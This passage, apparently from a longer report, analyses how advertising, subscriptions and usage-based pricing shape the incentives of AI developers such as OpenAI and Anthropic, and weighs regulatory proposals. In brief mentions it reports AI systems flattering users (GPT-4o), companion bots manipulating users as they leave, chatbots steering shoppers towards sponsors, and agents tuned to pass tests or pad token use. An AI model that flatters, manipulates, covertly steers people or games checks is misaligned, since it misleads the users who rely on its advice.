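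The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* lists three alternatives the researcher suggested. Business customers could pay more so that others can use AI cheaply. An independent body could have real power over how the company uses people's data. Or users could control their data through a cooperative, as the members of MIDATA in Switzerland do with their health records.

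A developer that charged businesses extra might lose them to a cheaper competitor, so the charge would work best as a levy on every developer. A cooperative could refuse to let OpenAI use old conversations for ads, but ChatGPT must read the current conversation to answer it, and that conversation alone is often enough to choose an ad.

The independent body would address her worry most directly, but it is also the hardest proposal to get a company to accept. Managers have little reason to let outsiders block a profitable change, and a board that the company appoints and pays may be reluctant to block one. Meta funds its Oversight Board through a separate trust and has agreed to obey its rulings on individual posts, but the board has no control over how Meta sells ads. OpenAI could give a similar board a veto over changes to its five principles, and fund it ten years in advance so that the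 company could not cut its budget over a disagreement. A law might still be necessary, because a company that creates a board voluntarily can usually find a way to abolish it.

### Audits, loyalty and sensitive conversations

An independent auditor could compare answers with and without ads and inspect the training rewards. If companies object that this would expose trade secrets, the auditor could work under strict confidentiality terms, as financial auditors already do. The auditor could also repeat the tests after each major release, because a clean result might not hold after a model update.

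Compulsory audits could also raise free-speech problems in the United States, where courts are wary of laws that force companies to speak. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think that some purely factual disclosures, such as publishing a model's system prompt, would survive a court challenge. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. Publishing the prompt would reveal instructions to favour sponsors, like those used in the experiments, but not a preference learned in training. The groups also suggest using test results to back up claims that companies already make. OpenAI claims that its answers are independent, so regulators could ask for its evidence without making it say anything new.

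A legal duty of loyalty would go further than disclosure. The law professor Jack Balkin has argued that online companies should owe their users duties like those that doctors and lawyers owe their patients and clients. Under a strict version, a developer could not sell influence over a recommendation, even if it labeled the recommendation as paid. That could matter, because labels did little to change people's choices in the book experiment.

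Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, object that directors already owe a duty to shareholders, and that a company that depends on advertising cannot be loyal to both shareholders and users. A broad duty to users would be hard to apply, since they benefit from a free service as well as from impartial advice. A narrow duty that bans payments that change an assistant's recommendations, but still allows separate ads, would be more workable. Britain has a similar rule for financial advice. Since the end of 2012, it has banned product providers from paying commission to advisers on most new retail investments, and advisers now charge their clients instead.

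Limits on targeting could cover the gap that Markey found by barring companies from using sensitive conversations to choose later ads. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a model can reliably tell which of the billions of personal questions people ask are sensitive. A request for low-salt recipes may come from a keen cook or from someone who has just had a heart attack. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by letting companies match ads only to the current conversation, and only on a list of plainly commercial subjects such as travel or furniture. Developers would then earn less from each user, and some ads would be less relevant. Lawmakers could instead cap the amount of advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a cap can serve consumers better than either a ban or no limit.

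## What a fixed monthly fee rewards

Developers can also charge users directly, usually through a fixed monthly fee. ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro both cost $20 a month in the United States, however much the subscriber uses them within the plan's limits.

### The profit on one subscriber

Leaving aside training, staff and tax, a developer earns this much from each subscriber:

**profit = months subscribed × (monthly fee − messages per month × inference cost per message)**

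The table uses an assumed inference cost of 2 cents per message. A business would pay that much at Anthropic's list price for Sonnet 5.5 if the model read 5,000 tokens of earlier conversation and wrote 1,000, including its hidden reasoning. The real cost may be lower, though a message that triggers a web search or a long coding task could cost far more.

| Subscriber on a $20 plan | Messages a month | Inference cost a month | Profit a month | Profit over 25 months |
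|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 | $2 | $18 | $450 |
| Typical | 400 | $8 | $12 | $300 |
| Heavy | 2,000 | $40 | −$20 | −$500 |

Profit falls to zero at 1,000 messages a month, or about 33 a day. If the subscriber pays through an app store that keeps 30% of the fee, profit falls to zero at 700 messages a month.

If 4% of subscribers cancel each month, a subscriber stays 25 months on average. Backlinko cites card data in which 89% of ChatGPT subscribers were still paying one quarter after their first payment, and 74% after three quarters. That means 3 to 4% left each month, though the data were collected when ChatGPT had far fewer subscribers.

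If monthly cancellations fell from 4% to 3% of subscribers, the average stay would rise to 33 months and the profit on a typical subscriber would rise from $300 to $400. The developer would have to halve its inference cost to get the same increase in profit.

Extra use raises the developer's profit only if it makes subscribers stay longer. Another 100 messages a month from the typical subscriber would cost $2 and cut the monthly profit to $10, so the average stay would have to rise above 30 months to make up for it. The developer therefore gains from making its assistant a habit, but loses money on long conversations that don't make subscribers stay longer.

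A developer also has less incentive to move free users to a paid plan as the cost of serving subscribers rises, according to the theoretical model in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026).

### Limits on heavy use

Most software companies never had to worry about heavy users, because serving them cost almost nothing extra. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a study of AI pricing, notes that customers' use of AI varies by orders of magnitude, which pushes companies that charge a flat price towards limiting use. Even a high fee may not cover the cost of heavy use. According to Search Engine Land, Sam Altman has said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 Pro plan because subscribers used it so much.

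Anthropic ran into the same problem with Claude Code, its programming agent. In July 2025 it announced weekly limits, on top of existing ones that reset every five hours, and expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It said one person on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and others were sharing or reselling accounts. If so, the limits were probably good for most subscribers, who would otherwise have faced higher prices or slower service.

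Anthropic's prospectus shows how uneven use can be. Employees on its Enterprise plan who don't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The top 5% of Enterprise users, who do use Claude Code, spend about 20 times as much, according to GeekPark, a Chinese technology publication.

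Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had. A heavy user on a fixed fee may therefore be taking up chips that Anthropic could have rented to someone else for more money.

The prospectus also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the same customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic left individual Pro and Max subscribers out of this figure because a fixed fee can't show growth in spending. GeekPark takes the omission as a sign that individuals matter little to Anthropic. But the prospectus says that individuals often introduce Claude to their employers, which gives the company a good reason to keep them happy.

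A company can also reduce what subscribers get without changing the price. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that it has changed usage limits and may do so again, and that some changes have led to accusations of inadequate or misleading disclosure. A company can also slow the service, which is harder to notice than a lower limit. *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (2025) quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that processing "may be slowed down based on current demand".

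Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that recent limits frustrated many customers and predicts that investors will push Anthropic to stop subsidising use.

### Cheaper models and higher plans

Another way to save money is routing, which means sending easy questions to a cheaper model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. People who reached their usage limit got a smaller model.

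Routing easy questions to a fast model makes sense, because naming the capital of Peru doesn't take a long chain of reasoning. But users can't easily tell whether they got the fast model because their question was easy or to save the company money. The router broke on the day GPT-5 launched, which Altman said made the model seem "way dumber".

Saving money doesn't seem to have been the main purpose of GPT-5's router. Altman said that the share of Plus subscribers using a reasoning model each day rose from 7% to 24%, which must have raised costs. After complaints, OpenAI also let subscribers choose the model themselves and raised their limit on reasoning messages to 3,000 a week.

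Developers can also keep their best products for people who pay more. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, an agent that carries out continuing tasks, for paying users only. Altman told reporters to expect a product "for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI introduced a $500 monthly plan (Forlini, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, 2026). Dots reached the $20 Plus plan worldwide in December.

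Agents are expensive to run, which is a good reason to charge for Dots. But keeping it off the free plan also encourages people to subscribe, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive matters without knowing what Dots costs to run.

The Chinese technology column 数码速览 (2026) reports in *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* that OpenAI removed the cap on free text messages in August. A paid plan now has to offer something better than more messages.

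### What subscribers lose by leaving

A subscriber can cancel in a few minutes but may need much longer to teach a new assistant what the old one had learned. Claude's projects, memory and saved instructions provide context for recurring work, according to Sacra. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says Dots "learn what matters to you".

These features make an assistant more useful, but they also create switching costs, the time, money or data a customer loses by moving to a rival. If someone would need five hours to set up a new assistant and values their time at $20 an hour, moving costs them $100, or five months of fees. The old assistant can then get somewhat worse or more expensive before it is worth leaving.

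Users can take some of this information with them when they switch assistants. ChatGPT users can download their chats, and Anthropic provides a prompt that people can paste into another assistant to get a list of what it remembers, which they then give to Claude. The list can include someone's job and food allergies, but they would still have to reconnect their email and calendar, and the list can't recreate everything an agent has learned from months of corrections.

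Companies trying to win customers from a larger rival have good reason to make it easy to import data, while the market leader has more to lose from easy exports. European data-protection law gives people a right to move data to another service, but that right covers the data they have provided and probably not what a model has inferred about them.

### Whether the subscriber's interests come first

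The main argument for subscriptions is that the person who pays is also the person who uses the product. Anthropic argues this in its post rejecting ads, saying that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer". The word "only" is too strong, since Anthropic also saves money when subscribers use Claude less and gains when they find it hard to leave. But no advertiser benefits from a bad answer, and dissatisfied subscribers can stop paying.

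Some customers do switch. Forlini notes in her article on Anthropic's filing that software engineers have increasingly been using OpenAI's models after a series of price cuts. Anthropic has responded with discounts. Engineers are unusually good at judging what they buy, because they can run the code and see whether it works. Someone who asks for marriage advice may have little to judge it by except how it made them feel.

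People will also pay for flattery. GPT-4o was known for telling people what they wanted to hear. When OpenAI replaced it with the less warm GPT-5, customers asked for it back, and OpenAI restored it within days, but only for paying users.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, sell this kind of attachment directly. Luka removed erotic role-play from its companion app Replika in February 2023, and some users grieved as if they had lost a partner. A month later Luka restored the feature for existing users. The frontier developer xAI entered the same market in July 2025, when it launched Ani, a flirtatious animated character, for subscribers paying $30 a month.

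In a 2025 paper, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps and found that more than a third of the apps' replies were emotionally manipulative. Some tried to make the user feel guilty, and others hinted at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly because people were curious or angry.

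These apps earn money in several ways, so the results can't be attributed to subscriptions alone. Participants also said that manipulative replies made them more likely to quit the app, which would reduce subscription revenue if they did. One of the six apps, Flourish, never used these tactics, so a companion app can operate without them.

Companions can also do some good. In other experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A lonely user might reasonably think that is worth $20 a month. But the company receives the same $20 whether the companion helps someone through a lonely period or gradually replaces their friends.

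### Subscriptions that people forget

With the costs assumed above, an AI developer earns $20 a month from a subscriber who never opens the app and $12 from the typical user. A film-streaming company, by contrast, earns about the same from both, because showing one more film costs it very little.

Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney measured this kind of inertia in *Selling Subscriptions* (2025), using payment-card data for ten popular services. Cancellations jumped when a bank replaced a customer's card and the customer had to enter new details to keep the subscription. They estimated that inattention raised the sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service. They did not study AI subscriptions, which people may use more often and therefore remember better.

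The way a company presents its plans can also keep people subscribed. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,063 people. Paying subscribers tended to downgrade when offered one cheaper plan with ads, but to keep their current plan when offered two. The paper suggests this is because comparing more plans takes effort and people dislike giving up what they have. Participants only said what they would choose, so the results may not match what people do with their own money.

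Companies can also lose customers because of inertia. In a field experiment with more than two million readers of a European newspaper, Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain found that 24 to 36% fewer people accepted a trial if it renewed automatically. Many people apparently decline because they know they will forget to cancel.

US law requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. But easy cancellation doesn't help people who have forgotten they are paying. California also requires sellers to send a yearly reminder, and Kagi, a paid search engine with an AI assistant, credits subscribers for any month in which they don't use it.

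OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same at little cost if few of their subscribers are inactive. Neither has published how many are, so ChatGPT's high retention could reflect satisfaction, forgetfulness or both.

### Who pays and who cannot

In December 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, so roughly one user in twelve pays (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). The total includes business plans. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users out of more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in fifteen. The paying share has therefore grown, but much less than the increase from 50 million to 100 million suggests.

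Many of the others could pay but don't think it's worth it. In a survey at Middlebury, a selective American college, only 11.4% of students who used AI paid for any AI service, according to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025). Men and Asian students were more likely to pay, possibly because they used AI more.

For much of the world, though, $20 a month is a lot of money. A year of ChatGPT Plus at that price costs about 9% of India's economic output per person, compared with 0.3% in the United States. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* reports that almost 90% of users live outside the United States and Canada. More than half of active users mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*. Some people also lack a bank card, or live somewhere the companies don't sell subscriptions, such as mainland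 China.

OpenAI makes its Go plan more affordable in India by charging about $5 a month, which brings the yearly cost down to about 2% of the country's output per person. Anthropic gives non-profits a large discount, and said in February that it might consider cheaper plans and regional prices where there was clear demand.

But a chip costs about as much to run for a user in Mumbai as for one in New York. At 2 cents a message, a $5 plan breaks even at 250 messages a month, compared with 1,000 for a $20 plan. To avoid losing money on regular users of the $5 plan, the developer needs a cheaper model, tighter limits or another source of income. OpenAI's Go plan, for example, can show ads.

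## How ad-supported and paid plans affect each other

Ads on Go bring in little compared with its subscription fee. EconoTimes reported a pre-holiday run rate of $2 billion for ads, which is a little under $2 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

| ChatGPT plan | Monthly price in the United States | Revenue per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Free | None | About $2, from ads |
| Go | $8 | $96, plus a little from ads |
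| Plus | $20 | $240 |
| Pro | $200 | $2,400 |

The $2 is an average, and some users must bring in far more than others. But even if a tenth of users generated all the ad revenue, each would bring in about $17, less than a fifth of what a Go subscriber pays.

### What a free user is worth

If each message costs 2 cents, as assumed earlier, someone who asks ChatGPT one question a day costs $7.30 a year to serve. Ads would cover about a quarter of that. OpenAI may spend less than 2 cents on a free user's message, but for now a free user is probably worth more as a possible subscriber than as someone who sees ads.

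The typical $20 subscriber in the earlier example earns the developer $300 over 25 months, as much as 150 free users bring in from a year of ads. The ads therefore lose money if they put off more than one would-be subscriber for every 150 free users. If they instead annoy one more free user in 150 enough to pay for an ad-free plan, they are worth twice their ad revenue.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger. The number of paying subscribers grew quickly between February and December, while ads spread to dozens of countries. But OpenAI also improved its paid plans over the same period, so subscriptions might have grown faster or slower without ads. OpenAI could find out by turning off ads for a random group of free users and counting how many subscribe.

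The balance between ad revenue and lost subscriptions could also change. If OpenAI reached its goal of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030 with today's number of users, each user would bring in about $83 a year. Ad revenue would then cover the lost subscriptions unless ads kept more than one in four free users from subscribing.

### When to leave an ad out

Luyang Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University turn this trade-off into a rule for individual answers in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*. In their model, a free user asks a question and the developer replies with or without an ad. The user then either uses the answer or goes elsewhere, perhaps to a rival. Three variables sum up each user's history:

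- **Ad-free experience** grows whenever the user relies on an answer without an ad. It makes them more likely to stay and to subscribe.
- **Ad exposure** grows whenever they use an answer with an ad. It makes them more likely to leave for good.
- **Subscription status** changes from no to yes once their ad-free experience passes a threshold, which depends on the price and on how many ads they have seen.

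The developer should show an ad only if:

**R × P ≥ β × (value of the user after an ad-free answer − value of the user after an answer with an ad)**

R is what the ad earns if the user engages with the answer, and P is the chance that they do. The values on the right are the future profits the developer can expect from that user, and β makes later profits count for less. The inference cost is the same with or without an ad, so it cancels out.

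By the earlier estimate, OpenAI earns about 1.7 cents each time it shows an ad in ChatGPT. If a subscriber is worth $300, an ad is worth showing only if it lowers the user's chance of ever subscribing by less than about 1 in 18,000. OpenAI could not detect an effect that small from a single ad, but it could measure the combined effect of a year of ads.

The rule favours showing ads on questions that advertisers pay well for, such as which mattress to buy, and to people who don't mind ads much. It favours ad-free answers when a good answer would impress the user or the user is close to subscribing. A developer that cares more about future profits should show fewer ads.

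Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 users over 20 rounds. Showing ads every time raised early revenue but left fewer users and subscribers. Never showing ads produced the most subscribers but had the highest short-term cost. Dropping ads later did not make up for having shown them at the start. In some runs, total profit was higher when ads paid less. A developer that always chose well could not lose from higher ad prices, because it could show the same ads and earn more from each. Unless the lower profit at higher ad prices was due to chance, it must come from a short-sighted developer showing too many ads when prices are high.

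These results come from the simulation's settings, not from data on real users. The paper also makes conflicting assumptions about whether ads encourage people to subscribe. In the main model, seeing more ads makes people more willing to subscribe, because they will pay to escape them, but in a variant in the appendix it makes them less likely to subscribe.

### Whether rivals reduce the number of ads

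In the same model, better rivals push a developer towards fewer ads, for two reasons. More users ignore an answer with an ad and go elsewhere, so the ad earns less. Users are also harder to keep, so an ad-free answer does more to protect the developer's future profits.

The first reason is sound, but Zhang and colleagues assume the second to get their result. Competition could have the opposite effect. If a user will probably leave for a rival anyway, the developer has less future profit to protect and more reason to take the ad money now.

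The main model also assumes that subscribers never leave, however good the rivals become, but in the card data mentioned earlier, about 3 to 4% of ChatGPT's subscribers left each month. If competition raised that from 4% to 8%, the typical subscriber would be worth $150 instead of $300, and ads could put off twice as many potential subscribers before the ads lost money overall. Zhang and colleagues show that a similar rule still works when subscribers can leave, but it would allow more ads.

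So far, competition from the ad-free Claude has not stopped OpenAI from steadily expanding the ads in ChatGPT.

### Choosing quality, ads and prices together

Zhang and colleagues take the subscription price as given, while Ji and colleagues let the developer design the whole range of plans, choosing the quality, number of ads and price of each. Higher quality can mean a better model, more reasoning or a larger usage allowance.

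In a simplified case, suppose people's valuations of quality are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Someone at 0.6 would pay up to 0.6 for each unit of quality. Giving someone quality q costs the developer q²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The developer can't see anyone's valuation, so it offers several plans and lets people choose.

Without ads, improving a cheap plan tempts people on better plans to switch down, so the developer has to cut the prices of those plans. Adding a unit of quality for people who value it at 0.6 brings in 0.6 from them, but costs 0.4 in price cuts for the 40% of people with higher valuations. The developer keeps 0.2, so it raises quality until providing the next unit would cost 0.2. At a valuation of 0.5, the price cuts equal the gain, and the developer offers nothing to people with lower valuations.

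Now suppose that ads earn 0.3 for each unit of quality and destroy 40% of its value to the user. Ads earn more on a better service because, for example, a model that understands the user's needs can match ads to them more closely. With θ for the valuation, the developer's return on a unit of quality becomes:

**0.6 × (2θ − 1) + 0.3**

At a valuation of 0.4, the return is 0.18, so someone who had no service before now gets a plan with a quality of 0.18. The return reaches zero at a valuation of 0.25, so the developer now serves people with valuations down to 0.25 instead of 0.5. Above 0.875, ads would cost the developer more in lost fees than they earn, so plans for people with those valuations have no ads.

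The table shows what five people get. Usable quality is what remains after the damage from ads.

| Valuation | Usable quality without ads | Price without ads | Usable quality when the developer can sell ads | Price when the developer can sell ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | None | None | None |
| 0.4 | None | None | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
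| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The person at 0.8 gets a worse service but pays so much less that they are better off overall. Users' total benefit, minus what they pay, rises from 0.042 to 0.053. The person at 0.4 pays a small fee and sees ads, much like a Go subscriber.

### Why ad-free subscribers can end up paying more

In this example, the highest price stays at 0.75 because ads have two effects that cancel out. Ads make the plans for people below about 0.64 more useful, which gives subscribers better alternatives and pushes the highest price down. They also make the plans for people between about 0.64 and 0.875 less useful, which pushes that price up.

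In the full model, the price of the ad-free plan rises because Ji and colleagues assume that some ad revenue doesn't depend on answer quality. For instance, an advertiser that pays per view pays even if the answer is bad. This revenue makes it profitable to put a few ads on the plans just below the ad-free one. The ads make those plans worse, so ad-free subscribers have less reason to downgrade, and the developer can charge them more for the same service.

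If a full load of ads earns an extra 0.025 per user in this way, people with valuations up to about 0.945 see at least some ads, and the top price rises from 0.75 to about 0.76. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, everyone on an ad-free or partly ad-supported plan is worse off than they would be without ads. Ad-free subscribers lose only the extra money they pay the developer.

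A price increase of less than 2% would be hard to spot. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month before the ads began and still does, but OpenAI might have cut the price or raised the usage limits if it had never sold ads. Most ChatGPT ad campaigns now use bids per click or per outcome. If these payments depend more than payments per view on how well an ad matches the user's needs, the pressure on the top price should be weaker.

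In Ji and colleagues' model, the developer also has a reason to leave ads somewhat annoying. A slightly unpleasant ad-supported plan can offer a capable AI model without attracting many subscribers away from the paid plans. When ads are more damaging, the developer gives some people in the bottom half a more capable AI model, although they don't necessarily get more use out of it.

### When a limit on ads helps users

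Limiting ads makes the cheap plans more pleasant but reduces the money that pays for them. The next table compares users' total benefit in the worked case with that in an example from Ji and colleagues, where ads are far more damaging but also more profitable.

| Damage from a full load of ads | No limit | Partial cap | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of quality | 0.053 | 0.046 (cap at half the full load) | 0.042 |
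| 90% of quality | 0.032 | 0.049 (cap at 78% of the full load) | 0.042 |

When ads reduce quality by 40%, any cap on ads makes users worse off overall. Halving the ads would leave everyone with a valuation below 0.41 without a service.

When ads destroy 90% of the value of ad-supported plans, the developer can charge subscribers more because they have no better alternative. A moderate cap on ads improves those plans and forces the developer to offer subscribers a better deal. A much tighter cap removes the developer's reason to serve people at the bottom of the market, and users' total benefit falls again, then partly recovers under a complete ban.

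The case for a cap therefore depends on how much damage ads do, which Ji and colleagues did not measure. A labelled ad below an answer probably destroys much less than 90% of the answer's value. A sponsored recommendation that sends someone to the wrong product could come closer to that figure. The model therefore gives more support to limits on paid influence over answers than to limits on the number of ads kept separate from them. It leaves out other reasons for restricting ads, such as protecting children, which is part of Senator Markey's bill.

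### What cheaper computing would change

In Ji and colleagues' model, cheaper computing leads the developer to raise quality and show no more ads than before. Ads take more value away from a better service, so more people get an ad-free plan. In the worked example with a top price of 0.76, halving the cost of quality would raise the share of people with an ad-free plan from about 5% to 9% and leave no user worse off.

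The developer's ad revenue can still grow because each remaining ad appears in a more useful conversation. In an example from Ji and colleagues, halving the cost raises ad revenue by 3.6%, even though nobody sees more ads.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the outlook is less hopeful for people who are close to subscribing. If free answers become cheaper to produce, the developer loses less by keeping those people on the free plan and showing them ads. If serving subscribers also becomes cheaper, the developer has more reason to win them over with ad-free answers, so the result depends on which cost falls further.

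If ads became profitable enough, separate plans could disappear. In an extension of their model with three groups of users, Ji and colleagues find that the developer eventually gives everyone its best quality for free, with heavy advertising. This requires ads to earn more from each unit of quality than even the user most willing to pay would spend on it. ChatGPT is far from that point, since ads bring in about $2 a year per user, compared with $240 for a Plus subscription.

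### Assumptions that could change the results

Both models have a single developer choosing its plans and include rivals only in simplified form. A ChatGPT subscriber who faces a higher price can move to Claude or Gemini, which limits how much OpenAI can gain by making its cheaper plans worse. Ji and colleagues try a version in which competition returns some of the developer's gains to users. In that version, some low-end users still gain from ads and ad-free users still lose, but rivals don't set their own prices.

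Ji and colleagues also assume that users know how much ads reduce the quality of their service. Users may not, since most shoppers in the experiments on sponsored recommendations did not notice when a chatbot was steering them. In the worked case, the ad-free plan exists because ads would cost the keenest users 0.4 per unit of quality and earn the developer only 0.3. If ads still reduced the value by 40% but these users noticed a loss of only 25%, the amount they would pay would fall by only 0.25 per unit. That is less than the ads would earn, so the developer would put ads on every plan.

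OpenAI's promise to keep an ad-free paid plan guards against this. But *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI did not rule out extending ads to other paid plans. The model assumes that a developer announces its plans and sticks to them, whereas OpenAI can change its usage limits, prices and ads at any time.

People in Ji and colleagues' model differ in only one way, so those who value quality most will also pay most and lose most from ads. But a student with little money may value good answers as much as a lawyer does. Because the student can't pay much, the model would treat them as caring little about quality and understate what free access is worth to them.

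Neither plan allows advertising to affect training. But developers choose between versions of a model partly by testing them on users, and about eleven in twelve ChatGPT users don't pay, so a test on a random sample would mostly measure what brings free users back. If the free and paid plans share a model, subscribers who pay $20 to avoid ads still get the version that won that test, and advertising will have influenced that choice. A developer could reduce this problem by testing on subscribers separately.

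### What users say they prefer

In surveys, many people choose ads over a fee when the free service is good enough. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla asked 305 Americans to imagine that ChatGPT was offering new plans. One group chose between a limited free plan and a full plan at $20 a month, and 66% took the free plan. A second group could also choose a full-featured free plan with ads, and 70% took it, while only 12% chose to pay. In the second group, 73% of free users and 55% of existing subscribers chose the ad plan, though the group included only 33 subscribers.

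That offer was more generous than ChatGPT's real free plan, which keeps some of the best features for subscribers. A second experiment added a $10 plan with ads, the closest match to Go. It was the least popular of the four plans, with an average desirability score of 35, compared with 52 for the free plan with ads and 45 for the $20 plan without them. People may dislike paying and still seeing ads, even if the combination suits the developer.

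The 45 subscribers who rated all four plans preferred the ad-free one, rating it 72 compared with 40 for the free plan with ads. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla attribute the change from the first experiment to the larger number of options. But they also made the free plan with ads worse in the second experiment, adding an ad after every search and removing access to new features. That alone could explain why fewer subscribers wanted to switch.

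Ads may also make people less willing to share information with an assistant. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users by the research firm Zappi, in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. If those people stopped sharing their budget or details of their work, they would get worse advice and less relevant ads. The free plan would also become a poorer introduction to the paid one.

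## What selling by use to businesses and governments rewards

Under usage-based pricing, a developer charges for the amount of model use, usually per token. A heavy user on a $20 plan can cost the developer money, but a business that pays by the token becomes more profitable the more it uses the model:

**profit = tokens sold × (price per token − inference cost per token)**

Like the earlier formula for subscribers, this leaves out training, staff and tax. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

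### One coding task at two lengths

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug. One version of the agent goes straight to the right file and finishes in 200,000 tokens. Another reads more of the code, tries two fixes, reruns its tests and uses 500,000 tokens. Both versions read 90% of their tokens and write the rest.

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, a recent high-end model, as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. The table uses those prices and an assumed inference cost of 15% of the price. It leaves out discounts for text the model has already processed.

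| | 200,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Price to a customer who pays by use | $2.80 | $7.00 |
| Inference cost | $0.42 | $1.05 |
| Developer's profit if the customer pays by use | $2.38 | $5.95 |
| Change in the developer's profit if the customer pays a fixed fee | −$0.42 | −$1.05 |

A developer that charges by use earns two and a half times as much from the longer run as from the shorter one. To earn as much from the efficient agent, it would have to sell two and a half times as many tasks.

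The longer run can be worth the extra $4.20. If the added checking prevents a failure in one of every ten tasks, and each failure costs $50 of an engineer's time, it saves the customer an average of $5 per task. But the customer can't easily tell useful checking from padding in a single task, and also pays for failed attempts.

Over thousands of tasks, the difference becomes noticeable in the bill. Forrester reports that some organisations have already cut back because of token costs. A buyer can also give two companies' agents the same hundred bugs and compare the cost per working fix. A rival that needs only 200,000 tokens could charge twice as much per token and still be cheaper.

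A chip shortage also weakens the incentive to pad. If a developer's chips are already fully used, a task that takes 500,000 tokens displaces other work that would have earned the same amount.

Payment by result would reverse the incentive. If the customer paid $5 for each working fix, the developer would keep $4.58 after the short run and $3.95 after the long one. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent, has charged 99 cents for each question the agent resolves. Deciding what counts as a result is difficult. Intercom has counted a question as resolved if the person asking it leaves without requesting more help, which could include someone who gave up.

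### What professional buyers reward

Businesses can check an agent's work more thoroughly than most consumers. A software company can test every change, count how many its engineers later undo, and have its security staff examine how the developer stores its data. The developer gains by doing well on those checks. According to Sacra, Anthropic now offers Claude Security, which looks for vulnerabilities in customers' code. Mowshowitz mentions problems with data retention in Fable when explaining why Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter.

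These checks cover only part of what matters. Tests show whether code works today but not whether anyone will understand it in two years, so the developer has more reason to make its agent good at passing tests than at writing clear code. Holmstrom and Milgrom used the builder to describe this problem.

Usage-based pricing also favours products that do whole jobs. Even the shorter bug fix uses nearly 300 times as many tokens as a 500-word answer. Anthropic's Claude Code had an annualised run rate of nearly $400 million around August 2025, according to VentureBeat. By February 2026 it was above $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion for the whole company (Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation*, 2026). An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest reason for the company's growth.

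Anthropic's coding revenue extends beyond Claude Code, because other companies also buy access to Claude for their programming tools. AllMind cites a November 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so had an interest in the result. The survey of 495 American business decision-makers put Anthropic's share of corporate spending at 54% for coding AI and 40% for language models overall. OpenAI, which now earns more from businesses than from consumers, has a competing coding agent, Codex. OpenAI has no public prospectus, so there are no comparable accounts of what Codex earns or how much the company depends on its largest customers.

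A developer that sells whole jobs has a reason to persuade customers to hand over more work with less supervision. This can save the customer a lot of labour, but it also means fewer people are watching when an agent makes a mistake.

Customers who can move their spending quickly also reward rapid improvements in models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, four times what it spent on serving customers. Its revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered slow and blamed partly on unpopular models. He reads the company's prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

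That pressure could leave less time for safety testing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models increasingly carry out its safety research, and that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may become less able to measure their alignment. Subscribers and investors want better models too, so usage-based pricing is only one source of the pressure. But Forrester expects Anthropic to put cost savings ahead of new capabilities in Claude Code for a while, because shareholders will want profits.

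### A few large customers

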